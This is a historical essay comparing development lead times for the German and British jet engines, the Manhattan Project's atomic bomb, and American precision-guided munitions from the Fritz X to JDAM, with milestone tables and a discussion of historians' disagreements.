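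Kommando Nowotny had already tried to use the jets in combat and failed. In its first full month of operations it claimed 19 Allied aircraft but lost six jets in combat and another seven in accidents or after technical failures. Tyres made of synthetic and reclaimed rubber burst on landing. The engines responded so slowly to the throttle that a pilot who had begun his landing approach usually had to complete it. Allied fighters waited over the airfields to catch the jets at low speed. In November the commander of the fighter force, Adolf Galland, withdrew the unit for more training. He had concluded that it was a mistake to send the new aircraft into combat so early and in such small numbers.

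The Luftwaffe then started to prepare three day-fighter groups of 30 aircraft each, but training pilots took much longer than it expected. The winter weather was often too bad for flying, and every major American raid brought training to a halt. A dedicated training unit had existed only since November. An article from the military history publisher Osprey Publishing describes its course:

- Newer pilots first flew 20 hours in an ordinary fighter with the throttle fixed in one position, because they would not be able to adjust a jet's throttles at high altitude.
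- All pilots had three days of theory and some practice with the controls of a wingless training model.
- They then flew conventional twin-engined aircraft for five hours.
- After another day of theory and half a day of starting the engines and taxiing, they began to fly the jet.

Instructors considered this the bare minimum, and by the end of January the unit had only three two-seat jets for teaching. Some pilots got less training. Walther Hagenah, who converted early in 1945, told Price that his ground school lasted one afternoon and that no one let him look at the engine, because it was secret. Some pilots in his unit had only about a hundred hours of total flying experience.

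Training explains only some of the missing aircraft, since three full groups would have needed just 90. By October, Allied air attacks had destroyed 30 of the first 265, and others were lost in accidents and combat. Junkers was seriously short of fitters to receive and service the engines. Later that winter, according to Hagenah, transport was so chaotic that spare parts and engines often failed to reach the front.

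The Me 262 first attacked American bomber formations in large numbers in March 1945. On their best day, 31 March, the jets flew 58 sorties and shot down 16 aircraft, less than one per cent of the Allied force over Germany. The Luftwaffe accepted more than 1,200 in all, but the number with operational units peaked at about 180, on 9 April. The next day it sent up 55 and lost 27. Germany built enough jet fighters to affect the air war, but its trained units never had enough of them, so it did not field the Me 262 at scale.

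### Cheap substitute or technical lead?

By the end of the war German firms had built roughly 6,500 jet engines, compared with 745 in Britain and 296 in the United States. Historians disagree about whether this difference reflects a German technical lead. In 1980 Edward Constant wrote that Germany probably had "the most comprehensive programme for advanced turbojet development" of any power, and others have repeated this view.

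Hermione Giffard argued in a 2016 book that the German engines were cheap substitutes, which the Luftwaffe adopted because it could no longer get enough good piston engines. Mark Russell's review, which shares the book's title, *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, gives Giffard's main figures. A Jumo 004 took about 700 hours of labour to make, compared with 3,000 for a piston engine, although BMW had cut this to 1,250 for some of its piston engines by the end of the war. The British Welland took many times longer to build than the Jumo, but it ran for 150 hours between overhauls, compared with only 25 for the Jumo. About a third of the German engines never entered service because of quality problems. Britain and the United States already had superior piston engines and the resources to make them, so they could develop their jets more slowly and with the post-war market in mind.

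In *What is technical success?*, Giffard (2018) acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with piston engines. By the end of the war German industry was not making high-powered piston engines for fighters, so she had to use figures for bomber engines. The true saving on a fighter engine may therefore have been smaller.

Giffard also argues that Germany designed the jet engine so that concentration camp prisoners could make it. Junkers engines were made in the same tunnels in the Harz mountains as the V-2 rocket. The Deutsches Museum's *Turbojet engine* puts their output at about 2,400 in 1944 and 1945. Budrass agrees that the Jumo factories used a very large number of slave workers, but denies that anyone could have built such a complex machine under death camp conditions. Giffard replies that Budrass's evidence comes from two companies that did not make jet engines.

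Budrass rejects the idea of a cheap substitute altogether. In February 1939, before any jet had flown, the German Air Ministry planned to spend the equivalent of £2.27 million on jet and rocket engines over 1940 and 1941, whereas Power Jets received £1.3 million from the British government between 1939 and the end of 1943. Junkers began designing a version of the Jumo that used smaller amounts of scarce metals soon after the original first ran in October 1940. This version had hollow turbine blades, which shed heat better, and weighed 100 kilograms less. Budrass also argues that a longer-lasting engine would have been wasted. In 1942 the average Messerschmitt 109 fighter on the Eastern Front lasted 65 hours before the Luftwaffe lost it or wrote it off, and the average Focke-Wulf 190 in the west lasted only 25.

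Budrass has the better evidence on the engine's origins. Germany was paying for jets, and trying to use less nickel in them, years before it became desperate, so the Jumo was hardly a late improvisation. Giffard's account better fits what happened in service. Budrass says that Luftwaffe units had more than enough spare engines, but Hagenah remembered shortages, and Price considers the engine's short life the most important limit on the use of the Me 262. By accepting an engine with a 25-hour life, Germany got its jets into service at about the same time as Britain and in larger numbers, but it could not keep many of them flying.

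### From 1945 to the Korean War

American engineers kept working after the war with more time and better materials, but their engines still took years to mature. Mandeles gives dates for four of these engines, shown here as months from the first proposal. The 50-hour and 150-hour tests were endurance runs.

| Engine | First proposal | First run | 50-hour test | 150-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
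| J33 | May 1943 | 8 months | 25 months | 47 months |
| J35 | May 1943 | 11 months | 33 months | 55 months |
| J47 | February 1946 | 16 months | 26 months | 37 months |
| J57 | July 1947 | 23 months | 49 months | 77 months |

All four engines took longer to get from the first run to the 150-hour test than they had taken to reach the first run. For the J33 it took almost five times as long, since many faults show up only after long running. An aircraft could fly long before its engine was durable. Lockheed's XP-80A fighter made its first flight with a J33 in June 1944, a year before the engine passed its 50-hour test.

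Experience did not reliably shorten the process. The J47 reached 150 hours sooner than the two wartime engines, but the J57 took more than twice as long as the J47. The J57, which later powered the B-52 bomber, was a much more ambitious design.

Aircraft designers also had to catch up with the engines. The straight wings of wartime aircraft could not make full use of a jet's speed. In May 1945 Boeing's engineers reviewed captured German data on swept wings. Swept wings helped with speed but raised new problems of stability and control, and according to Mandeles, no one knew how to mount jet engines on them. Jets also burned so much fuel that the US Air Force at first expected the B-52 to use propellers, and jet engines did not play a dominant part in its design until October 1948.

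Fighters switched to jets sooner because they did not have to fly as far. By the start of the Korean War in June 1950, jets equipped most of the regular fighter squadrons of the American and British air forces. The date is approximate because each air force converted one squadron at a time and left piston-engined fighters with its reserves. The Soviet Union caught up quickly with British help. In 1947 Rolls-Royce sold it some of the company's best engines, and a Soviet version of one powered the MiG-15 fighters that met American jets over Korea in November 1950.

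### The jet's lead times

| Milestone | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | January 1930 | 1935 |
| Demonstration (first engine run) | April 1937 | September 1937 |
| First flight of an experimental jet | May 1941 | August 1939 |
| Prototype fighter | 1943 (Meteor) | July 1942 (Me 262) |
| Design freeze (engine) | July 1944 | June 1944 |
| First operational unit | July 1944 | July 1944 (9 fighter-bombers) |
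| Fielded at scale | About 1950 (most front-line fighters) | Not reached (peak of about 180 in units, April 1945) |
| Demonstration to first operational unit | 7¼ years | 6¾ years |
| Demonstration to scale | About 13 years | – |

Some histories, including the University of Cambridge chronology, date the Me 262's entry into service to October 1944, when it began to fight Allied bombers. Germany had flown a jet nearly two years before Britain, but that lead had disappeared by the time both countries had jets in service.

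Technical difficulty probably doesn't account for all 13 years. Britain was at peace for the last five of them, with plenty of piston-engined fighters left over from the war and much less reason to hurry. Peace explains less of the seven years it took to form a first operational unit, since Britain and Germany were at war for nearly five of them. But neither government treated the jet as urgent at first. The Luftwaffe waited ten months after the Me 262's first all-jet flight before deciding to mass-produce its engine, and Britain gave the Welland engine to a car maker because its best engine firms were busy.

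## How long did the atomic bomb take?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima just over six and a half years after two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. Governments spent roughly the first three of those years on committees and small experiments. Some months of planning followed, then about three years of full effort, most of it spent on factories to make the bomb's explosive material. The United States then needed roughly five more years to build up enough bombs, aircraft and trained people to fight a nuclear war.

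In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons. If these neutrons split other atoms, they start a chain reaction. Only two materials were practical for a bomb, and both were very hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a difference in weight of about one per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so they had to make it in nuclear reactors, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium. Enriched uranium and plutonium are both called fissile material.

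### Three years of hesitation

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and some physicists soon saw that the discovery might lead to a weapon. One of them, the refugee Leo Szilard, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, who heard of the letter in October 1939 and set up a Uranium Committee. The committee made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940. Enrico Fermi, who led the American work on chain reactions, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history.

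In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium-235 than most physicists assumed. Britain's MAUD committee spent over a year checking the idea and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years.

The British sent their findings to Washington, but heard nothing back. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to anyone. Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD committee, discovered this on a visit in August 1941 and took the case to other American scientists. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, had already received a draft through his London office by then.

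Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without his approval. Bush reorganised the work on 6 December, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and in January 1942 Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK".

Physicists made important discoveries in these three years, including plutonium. But most of the physicists worked in university laboratories with money from private foundations, so a government that believed the bomb would work could probably have built it sooner, though it is hard to say how much sooner. In May 1941 an American scientific panel correctly predicted that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945.

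### Factories before proof

In the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over most of the project from the scientists. On 13 August it created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. The first officer in charge was cautious, and in September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, who had supervised the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves moved to acquire a site in Tennessee, later called Oak Ridge, that his predecessor had put off buying.

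On 1 December 1942 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant. The next day, at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that at first produced half a watt. Roosevelt approved full-scale factories on 28 December. Bush had predicted in his report to the president that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and they were ready only a few weeks after that.

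Construction also ran ahead of design. Builders at Oak Ridge broke ground for the first uranium plant on 18 February 1943, a month before engineers settled its design. The engineers then could not draw blueprints fast enough to keep up. The plant's magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

### Why the Army built several kinds of plant at once

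In May 1942 the scientists in charge compared four ways of making fissile material, could not tell which was best, and recommended pursuing all four. That October Groves told scientists in Chicago that time was more valuable than money, and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out.

| Method | Early opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Many scientists' first choice in 1940 | Parts kept failing, and the project cancelled it in November 1942 |
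| Gaseous diffusion (forcing uranium gas through a fine barrier) | The MAUD committee's choice | Engineers still had no adequate barrier in early 1944; the plant later supplied partly enriched uranium |
| Electromagnetic separation | Rejected by the MAUD committee | The final stage in making uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Rejected by the Uranium Committee in 1940 | The Navy kept working on it, and Groves ordered a plant in 1944 |
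| Plutonium from reactors | Rejected by the MAUD committee | Supplied the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

Early expert opinion was a poor guide to how the bomb would be made. The MAUD committee was right that a bomb was possible, but it rejected both of the methods that produced the final material for the bombs of 1945. If the Americans had followed its advice and built only a gaseous diffusion plant, they would have started 1944 with an enormous building but without the barrier the process needed. By that summer, even the British had given up on the method.

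Groves eventually used the uranium plants in sequence, with the diffusion plants enriching the uranium slightly and the electromagnetic plant completing the enrichment. When he learned in the spring of 1944 that a Navy researcher, Philip Abelson, was building a thermal diffusion plant with 100 columns, he ordered one with 2,142 and gave the contractor 90 days to bring it into operation.

The project also saved time by going straight from the laboratory to full-scale uranium plants. Engineers normally build a small pilot plant first to find faults, but here they found them in the real plant. When the first section of the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed, and dirt and rust in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down on 15 December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four sections did not run together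 until April 1944, four months late. DuPont was more careful with plutonium and built a trial reactor at Oak Ridge, but it planned the full-size works at the same time.

The electromagnetic plant took 14 months from groundbreaking until its first four sections ran together. If the Army had started on a second method only after the first had failed, it would probably not have had a bomb in 1945. No one can say exactly how much time it saved by building the plants in parallel.

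### Where the money and the workers went

The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein breaks this down by site:

- Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 63 per cent.
- Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, took 21 per cent.
- Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

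The rest went on raw materials, other research, overheads and a back-up supply of heavy water for reactors. Wellerstein estimates that the plants for making fissile material accounted for about 80 per cent of all spending. Nearly three quarters of the total went on building and equipping sites, and a quarter on running them. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the project had needed its scientists but that they could never have built the bomb without industry.

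Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 workers in June 1944, less than two years after the Army took over, according to personnel records used in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos. Construction peaked early in 1944, more than a year before the first bomb, and after that the main task was running the plants.

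The peak figure understates how many people the project needed, because so many left. On average, 17 per cent of construction workers at Oak Ridge and 20 per cent at Hanford left each month. Allowing for this turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945, or about one American in 250.

Wellerstein, citing records found by the physicist Cameron Reed, estimates that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of all the electricity generated in the United States. Gosling repeats the popular but exaggerated claim that it used a seventh.

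### Waiting for material in 1945

Los Alamos froze its research on 5 March 1945 to concentrate on assembling and testing bombs, though it did not yet have enough fissile material for even one. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025), Wellerstein reconstructs the supply from declassified records. One of these is a barely legible graph of plutonium production that he measured pixel by pixel, so his plutonium figures are less reliable than his uranium figures.

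By early March, Los Alamos had received about 40 per cent of the uranium for one bomb. It had enough by mid-July, but would not have had enough for a second bomb of the same type until mid-September. Hanford had separated about a quarter of the plutonium needed for one bomb by the end of April, and enough for three by the end of July.

The Army used the fissile material almost as soon as it became available. It exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test. It dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Wellerstein concludes that the supply of fissile material determined when the bombings took place.

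Designing the bomb was also difficult and could have delayed it. Los Alamos finished its research only four months before the Trinity test, so if the plants had delivered their material a year earlier, the design might not have been ready. Finishing the design a year earlier would have made little difference to when the bomb was ready, because it still needed the material from the plants.

### Nine bombs in 1946

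The Army Air Forces began preparing to drop the atomic bomb long before one existed. In January 1944 mechanics began altering a B-29, the largest American bomber, to carry the longer of the two planned bombs. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wendover's Atomic Secret*, this first conversion took 6,000 hours of work. The unit that was to drop the bomb, the 509th Composite Group, formed in December 1944. According to Air & Space Magazine's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*, the group had 15 converted bombers for its crews at its training base in Utah and five more for test drops. The crews practised with dummy bombs, much as the RAF had practised interceptions before it had radar.

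The Brookings Institution estimates that converting 46 bombers, training the group and supporting it in the Pacific cost $76 million in 1996 prices, compared with $20 billion for the Manhattan Project.

The 509th was ready to drop the first bombs as soon as they arrived, but the United States did not yet have an arsenal. Published figures for how many bombs it had over the next few years differ widely.

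| Year | Official figure | Older estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The official figures are in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The older estimates are in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, by NRDC, an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, and in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, part of a standard collection of American historical statistics. Some of the difference may come from counting at different times of year. The lead times below use the official figures, which are the better guide because they come from the government's own records.

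By the end of 1946, fissile material was no longer the main limit on building bombs. According to Wellerstein's figures, Hanford had separated enough plutonium for about 43 Nagasaki-type bombs. The war and two tests in the Pacific had used four, but the official stockpile was only nine. The remaining plutonium still had to be made into bombs, and the people who could do that were leaving. More than 10,000 workers left the project at the end of the war, and employment kept falling until late 1946. Hanford also shut down one of its reactors in March 1946 to preserve the reactor's working life, and by early 1947 the site was producing less than half as much plutonium each month as in November 1945.

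The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bombs in January 1947. That April it told President Truman that the stockpile was very small, that none of the bombs was assembled, and that few people knew how to assemble one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012). Military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

Assembly was slow even with a trained team. The historian David Alan Rosenberg writes that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb, and that as late as 1948 only about 30 B-29s could carry the weapon. Norris notes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) that each plane could carry only one bomb.

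The crews were not reliably accurate either. In July 1946 a B-29 from the 509th dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll. The crew had practised for months, the weather was perfect and the target was a battleship painted bright red, but the bomb missed by more than 500 yards. Investigators never settled on a cause. The air force blamed the bomb's poor aerodynamics and complained that secrecy kept its officers from learning enough about a weapon they were supposed to use.

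The arsenal became much more usable between 1948 and 1950. The Mark 4, the first atomic bomb designed for production in quantity, replaced the hand-built wartime type. The government built 43 bombs in 1948, 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950, and retired 135 in 1950. Strategic Air Command, which the air force had created in 1946 to run its long-range bombers, bought in-flight refuelling equipment in 1948 and added refuelling to its training in 1950. B-29s that could carry atomic bombs moved to Britain in 1949.

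No single number of bombs clearly marks the point at which the arsenal reached a useful scale. In September 1945, air force planners asked Groves for at least 123 bombs, which he thought excessive. The stockpile passed that number in 1949 and the later estimate of 400 in 1951. A reasonable middle choice is 1950, when the stockpile held 299 bombs.

### Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

Germany started first, and when the war began it was the only country with an office devoted to the military uses of nuclear energy. By the winter of 1941–42 it had spent about as much as the United States, with similar results. In 1942 German army officials concluded that no one could produce a bomb during the war and kept the work in the laboratory, and in June Hitler refused to give it more support. But that summer the US Army began planning factories. Germany had still not achieved a chain reaction when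 the war ended.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense study attributes some of this to bad luck, including a reactor experiment in Leipzig that overheated and exploded, but considers the lack of resources more important. Better physics alone would not have given Germany a bomb, because it was fighting a long war on several fronts and could hardly have spared the labour and materials for its own Oak Ridge.

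Japan never came close to building a bomb. Its scientists calculated that a serious project would need a tenth of the country's electricity and half its copper, and many of them thought that even the United States could not build a bomb in time. The army and navy ran separate projects. The larger one had fewer than 15 full-time staff in early 1945, and had failed to separate any uranium-235 by the time American bombs destroyed its building that April. On 21 July 1945, five days after the American Trinity test, the scientists on the other project agreed that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely during the war.

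The Soviet Union expanded its atomic programme towards the end of the war and tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and before the United States had finished building a usable arsenal. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had given them American secrets that could save them research. But the Soviets still had to build the plants, and by estimates that Wellerstein cites, their project employed about 600,000 people, more than the American one had needed by August 1945.

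### The bomb's lead times

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 |
| Idea (Frisch and Peierls's calculation) | February 1940 |
| Demonstration (first chain reaction) | December 1942 |
| Design freeze | March 1945 |
| Prototype (Trinity test) | July 1945 |
| First operational unit (509th Composite Group) | August 1945 |
| Fielded at scale (299 bombs) | About 1950 |
| **Demonstration to first use** | **2 years 8 months** |
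| **Demonstration to usable arsenal** | **About 7½ years** |

The two lead times are just over 6½ years and about 11½ years when counted from the discovery of fission. The shorter figures depend on treating Fermi's reactor as the demonstration. The reactor proved that a slow, controlled chain reaction was possible, but no one had proof that a bomb would explode until three weeks before Hiroshima.

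The bomb went from demonstration to first use much faster than the jet engine, which took about seven years to reach a first operational unit. Much of the difference came from money and from the decision to build factories before the science was complete. The years after 1945 are a poor guide to how fast a country at war could have built an arsenal. In October 1945 Hanford produced enough plutonium for about three bombs, and at that rate it would have produced enough for nearly 40 more within a year.

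## How long did precision-guided munitions take?

German aircraft sank a battleship with guided bombs in 1943, but nearly 60 years passed before guided weapons made up most of the munitions American aircraft used in a major war. Radar, the jet engine and the atomic bomb all reached use at scale far sooner. Engineering accounts for only part of the delay. The US Air Force developed a laser-guided bomb in about three years, and more than half of the bombs dropped in its first combat trial, in 1968, were direct hits. But the Air Force did not make guided weapons the basis of its bombing until after the Gulf War of 1991.

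### How a bomb finds its target

The usual measure of bombing accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half the bombs land. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) gives a CEP of 500 feet for American pilots dive-bombing heavily defended targets in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, and 10 to 15 feet for laser-guided bombs.

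If misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). If a bomb has to land within 25 feet to destroy its target, an air force would need about 1,330 bombs with a CEP of 500 feet for a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. With a CEP of 15 feet it would need two, as long as the guidance worked.

An operator in the aircraft steered the earliest guided bombs by radio and had to keep both the bomb and the target in sight until impact. Darkness or cloud made this impossible, and an enemy could jam the signal. By early 1944, a few months after Germany's first success, the Allies had a jamming ship ready, but Germany had already prepared a wire-guided version, according to David Mets's chapter in *Technology and the Air Force* (Neufeld, Watson and Chenoweth, 1997).

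A laser-guided bomb steers towards laser light reflected off its target. An aircraft or ground team has to keep a laser designator's beam on the target until the bomb lands, and the air has to be clear. A sensor in the bomb's nose, divided into quarters, detects which side the reflected light is coming from. The pilot has to drop the bomb into a cone of airspace above the target, which is about 6,000 feet wide at a height of 12,000 feet and narrower lower down.

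With satellite guidance, no one has to watch the target. The best-known example, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), is a tail kit for ordinary bombs. An inertial unit tracks the bomb's position from its movements, and signals from at least four Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites correct the errors. The crew enters the target's coordinates before releasing the bomb and can leave afterward. This works through cloud and smoke, but it depends on satellites and accurate coordinates. The basic kit also cannot follow a moving target.

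### The Second World War and Korea

In September 1943, 15 German bombers attacked the Italian fleet, which was sailing to surrender to the Allies. Each bomber carried one Fritz X, a radio-guided bomb. Two of the bombs hit and sank the battleship *Roma*.

The US Army Air Forces began using a radio-guided bomb called Azon in 1944. The name is short for "azimuth only", because the operator could steer the bomb left or right but not correct its range. It gave encouraging results in northern Italy and in the China-Burma-India theatre.

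When an aircraft dropped several Azon bombs at once, the one under control landed closer to the target, but the others scattered more widely than ordinary bombs. An ordinary bomb rolls as it falls, so small faults in its shape push it first one way and then the other. Azon had a gyroscope to stop the roll, because the operator could not have steered it otherwise, so the faults kept pushing it the same way. Testers in Florida tried tying four bombs together, but steel cables snapped, and nylon ropes stretched and then pulled the bombs into each other just below the aircraft. The testers eventually needed enough radio channels to steer each bomb separately.

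Other American guided weapons had mixed results. The Navy's Bat, a glide bomb that homed in on ships by radar, sank several Japanese vessels in 1945. The GB-4, a television-guided bomb, was unsatisfactory in combat, according to *From World War II to Drone Wars* (2025). Watts concludes that these weapons, which were few and experimental, had no major influence on the war.

Americans used Azon again in Korea, along with Razon, which operators could also steer in range, but they used very few of either. By then the Air Force was preparing mainly for nuclear war, in which a bomb could miss by a long way and still destroy its target. In 1948 it had set a CEP of 3,000 feet for bombing by radar. American airmen still relied mainly on unguided bombs when they went to war in Vietnam in the 1960s.

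### The laser-guided bomb

A panel advising the Air Force suggested guiding weapons by laser in 1958, two years before anyone had built a working laser. Between 1962 and 1965 the Army's Missile Command developed a pulsed laser and a detector that could find the laser's spot from a distance. The Air Force worried that new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would make repeated attacks on the same target too dangerous, and in spring 1965 it began a programme to put laser guidance on bombs.

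Two firms built competing prototypes of a guided bomb. Autonetics' bomb was more accurate at first, but Texas Instruments had a cheaper design. It could therefore afford eight test drops instead of four, and it improved its bomb during the tests. Four of its bombs landed within 10 to 27 feet of the target. Texas Instruments won a contract for 50 kits in May 1967.

The bomb, which became known as Paveway, went into combat a year later. One F-4 fighter circled while a crew member held a laser on the target through the cockpit canopy, and another F-4 dived and released the bomb. Crews dropped 76 between May and August 1968. President Johnson then halted the bombing of North Vietnam, and the new weapon attracted little attention in the jungles further south. In 1969 crews dropped 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version, and 61 per cent were direct hits.

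The attacks on the Thanh Hoa bridge, on a main supply route south of Hanoi, show how much this accuracy mattered. Over three years in the 1960s, American forces flew some 870 sorties against it and lost 11 planes without bringing down a span. When bombing resumed in April 1972, clouds kept the first strike from using lasers. On 13 May, 14 F-4s returned with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 ordinary ones. They knocked one end of the bridge off its support, closing it to trains for the rest of the year. In June, laser-guided bombs destroyed the generators of a hydroelectric plant without breaching the dam beneath them.

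Crews dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in the year from February 1972, and 48 per cent were direct hits. But the Air Force had only six of the new designator pods, which let an F-4 crew keep the laser on a target while diving and pulling away. With the older equipment, crews had to circle the target, which would have been close to suicidal over Hanoi. General John Vogt, who commanded the Air Force's part of the campaign, therefore planned his daytime attacks around using and protecting the six pods, but he lost two of them in July.

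### Nineteen years of doubt

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, called the results of 1972 "spectacularly good" and urged the service to build on them. In 1984 Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, said that guided weapons linked to sensors could achieve effects close to those of nuclear weapons.

The Air Force kept improving its laser-guided bombs, adding folding fins in the mid-1970s and later buying pods that could find targets at night. But it still planned to do most of its bombing with unguided weapons, for several reasons, some of them good.

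Weather was one limit on the use of laser-guided bombs. Vogt, who went on to command American air forces in Europe, said in 1975 that lasers were not the answer there because it was dark or extremely cloudy for nine months of the year. Even over North Vietnam, he recalled, crews could use the bombs for only one eight-hour period during an 11-day campaign in December 1972.

Cost also slowed adoption. The F-16 fighter, which entered service in the late 1970s, had a bombing computer so accurate that many officers thought it could do almost as well with cheap unguided bombs as with guided ones. They were nearly right on practice ranges, where pilots could fly low. In Watts's example, the aircraft dives at 45 degrees with an aiming error of five milliradians, or five feet for every thousand feet to the target. A bomb released at an altitude of 3,500 feet misses by about 25 feet. In the Gulf War,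 pilots often released at 18,000 feet to stay above anti-aircraft fire. From there, the same aiming error makes the bomb miss by 127 feet, not counting any error from the wind.

Laser guidance could be inexpensive. At mid-2000s prices, a complete bomb with the standard kit cost about $24,000. But a more advanced version, which pilots could release from very low altitude, cost $90,000 or more. The Air Force secretary ended that programme in 1985, with less than a tenth of the planned number in stock.

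Watts mostly blames the habits of fighter pilots. A pilot's standing in a squadron had long depended on skill at dive-bombing, which guided bombs made less important. Pilots also identified with their aircraft more than with its weapons, and the service preferred to spend its money on new aircraft. This explanation is partly a guess about motives, and Watts presents some of it as a suspicion.

### The Gulf War

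By 1991 the Air Force had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and attack them with laser-guided bombs. Planners in Washington and Riyadh built much of the air campaign against Iraq around these aircraft, although many senior officers still expected unguided bombs to do most of the damage. According to Air Force Magazine (2000), laser-guided bombs made up only 4.3 per cent of the munitions used but caused 75 per cent of the damage to Iraqi forces and infrastructure.

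Official studies disagree about how accurate guided bombs were in the Gulf War. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that F-117 stealth aircraft hit their aim points with nearly 80 per cent of their 2,065 bombs. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by Congress's auditors, found many such claims overstated or impossible to verify. GAO put the F-117's hit rate between 41 and 60 per cent, which it still considered highly effective. In 1996 GAO had also questioned whether the services should rely so much more on guided weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* replied that it was hard to imagine worse military advice.

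Neither side was entirely neutral. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and Watts, who defends the survey, led its work on the effects of the bombing. GAO was probably right that the armed forces and manufacturers had exaggerated. But even a hit rate of 41 per cent was far better than unguided bombs could achieve against a small target from a safe height, so the dispute gives little reason to think the Air Force was wrong to change course after the war.

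Both sides agreed that weather was a serious problem. F-117s released 42 bombs on the second day of the war, and 22 of them missed because of the weather. On the fortieth day, commanders cancelled all F-117 flights.

### JDAM

The manufacturer Northrop had already begun developing a solution, inertial guidance for ordinary bombs, around 1981. By 1985 Louis Cerrato, at the Air Force's weapons centre in Florida, was urging the service to adopt it. In early 1989 the Air Force successfully tested a bomb released at 20,000 feet and about five miles from its target, but neither the Air Force nor the Navy was interested enough to develop the tested design into a weapon. After the Gulf War exposed the limits of laser guidance, the two services merged their projects into the programme that became JDAM.

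With inertial guidance alone, half of JDAM bombs would have landed within about 30 metres of their target. Adding GPS, which the Pentagon had been developing since 1973, was expected to cut this distance to 13 metres. In the first 22 test drops, in 1996, it was 10.3 metres. JDAM entered service in December 1998.

The programme also kept the price down. Its manager, Terry Little, set a firm limit on the cost of each kit from the start and encouraged contractors to use commercial parts. The military paid an average of about $21,000 per kit up to 2005, while a Tomahawk cruise missile cost nearly $2 million.

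B-2 stealth bomber crews had started practising before JDAM was ready. In 1996 they received the first of 128 similar but more expensive kits, and that October three B-2s dropped 16 bombs on 16 targets, destroying 13 and damaging the rest. During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia over Kosovo, B-2s dropped 652 JDAMs with a CEP of about four metres. No other aircraft could use the weapon yet, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the Air Force quickly used up its stock. By 2001 almost all American combat aircraft could carry it. American forces used about 6,900 JDAMs in the first six months of the war in Afghanistan.

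### The guided share of munitions

Laser-guided bombs made up at most a third of one per cent of the more than eight million tons of munitions that American aircraft delivered in South-East Asia between 1962 and 1973. In 1991 guided weapons of all kinds made up 9 per cent of the munitions used, apparently counted by number of weapons rather than by weight. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for the counting method to explain. In NATO's short campaign in Bosnia in 1995, nearly all the munitions were guided.

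The number of guided weapons used in each major campaign did not rise steadily. Watts (2006), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, gives these totals:

| Campaign | Guided weapons used |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 17,162 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 6,708 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 12,001 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 17,799 |

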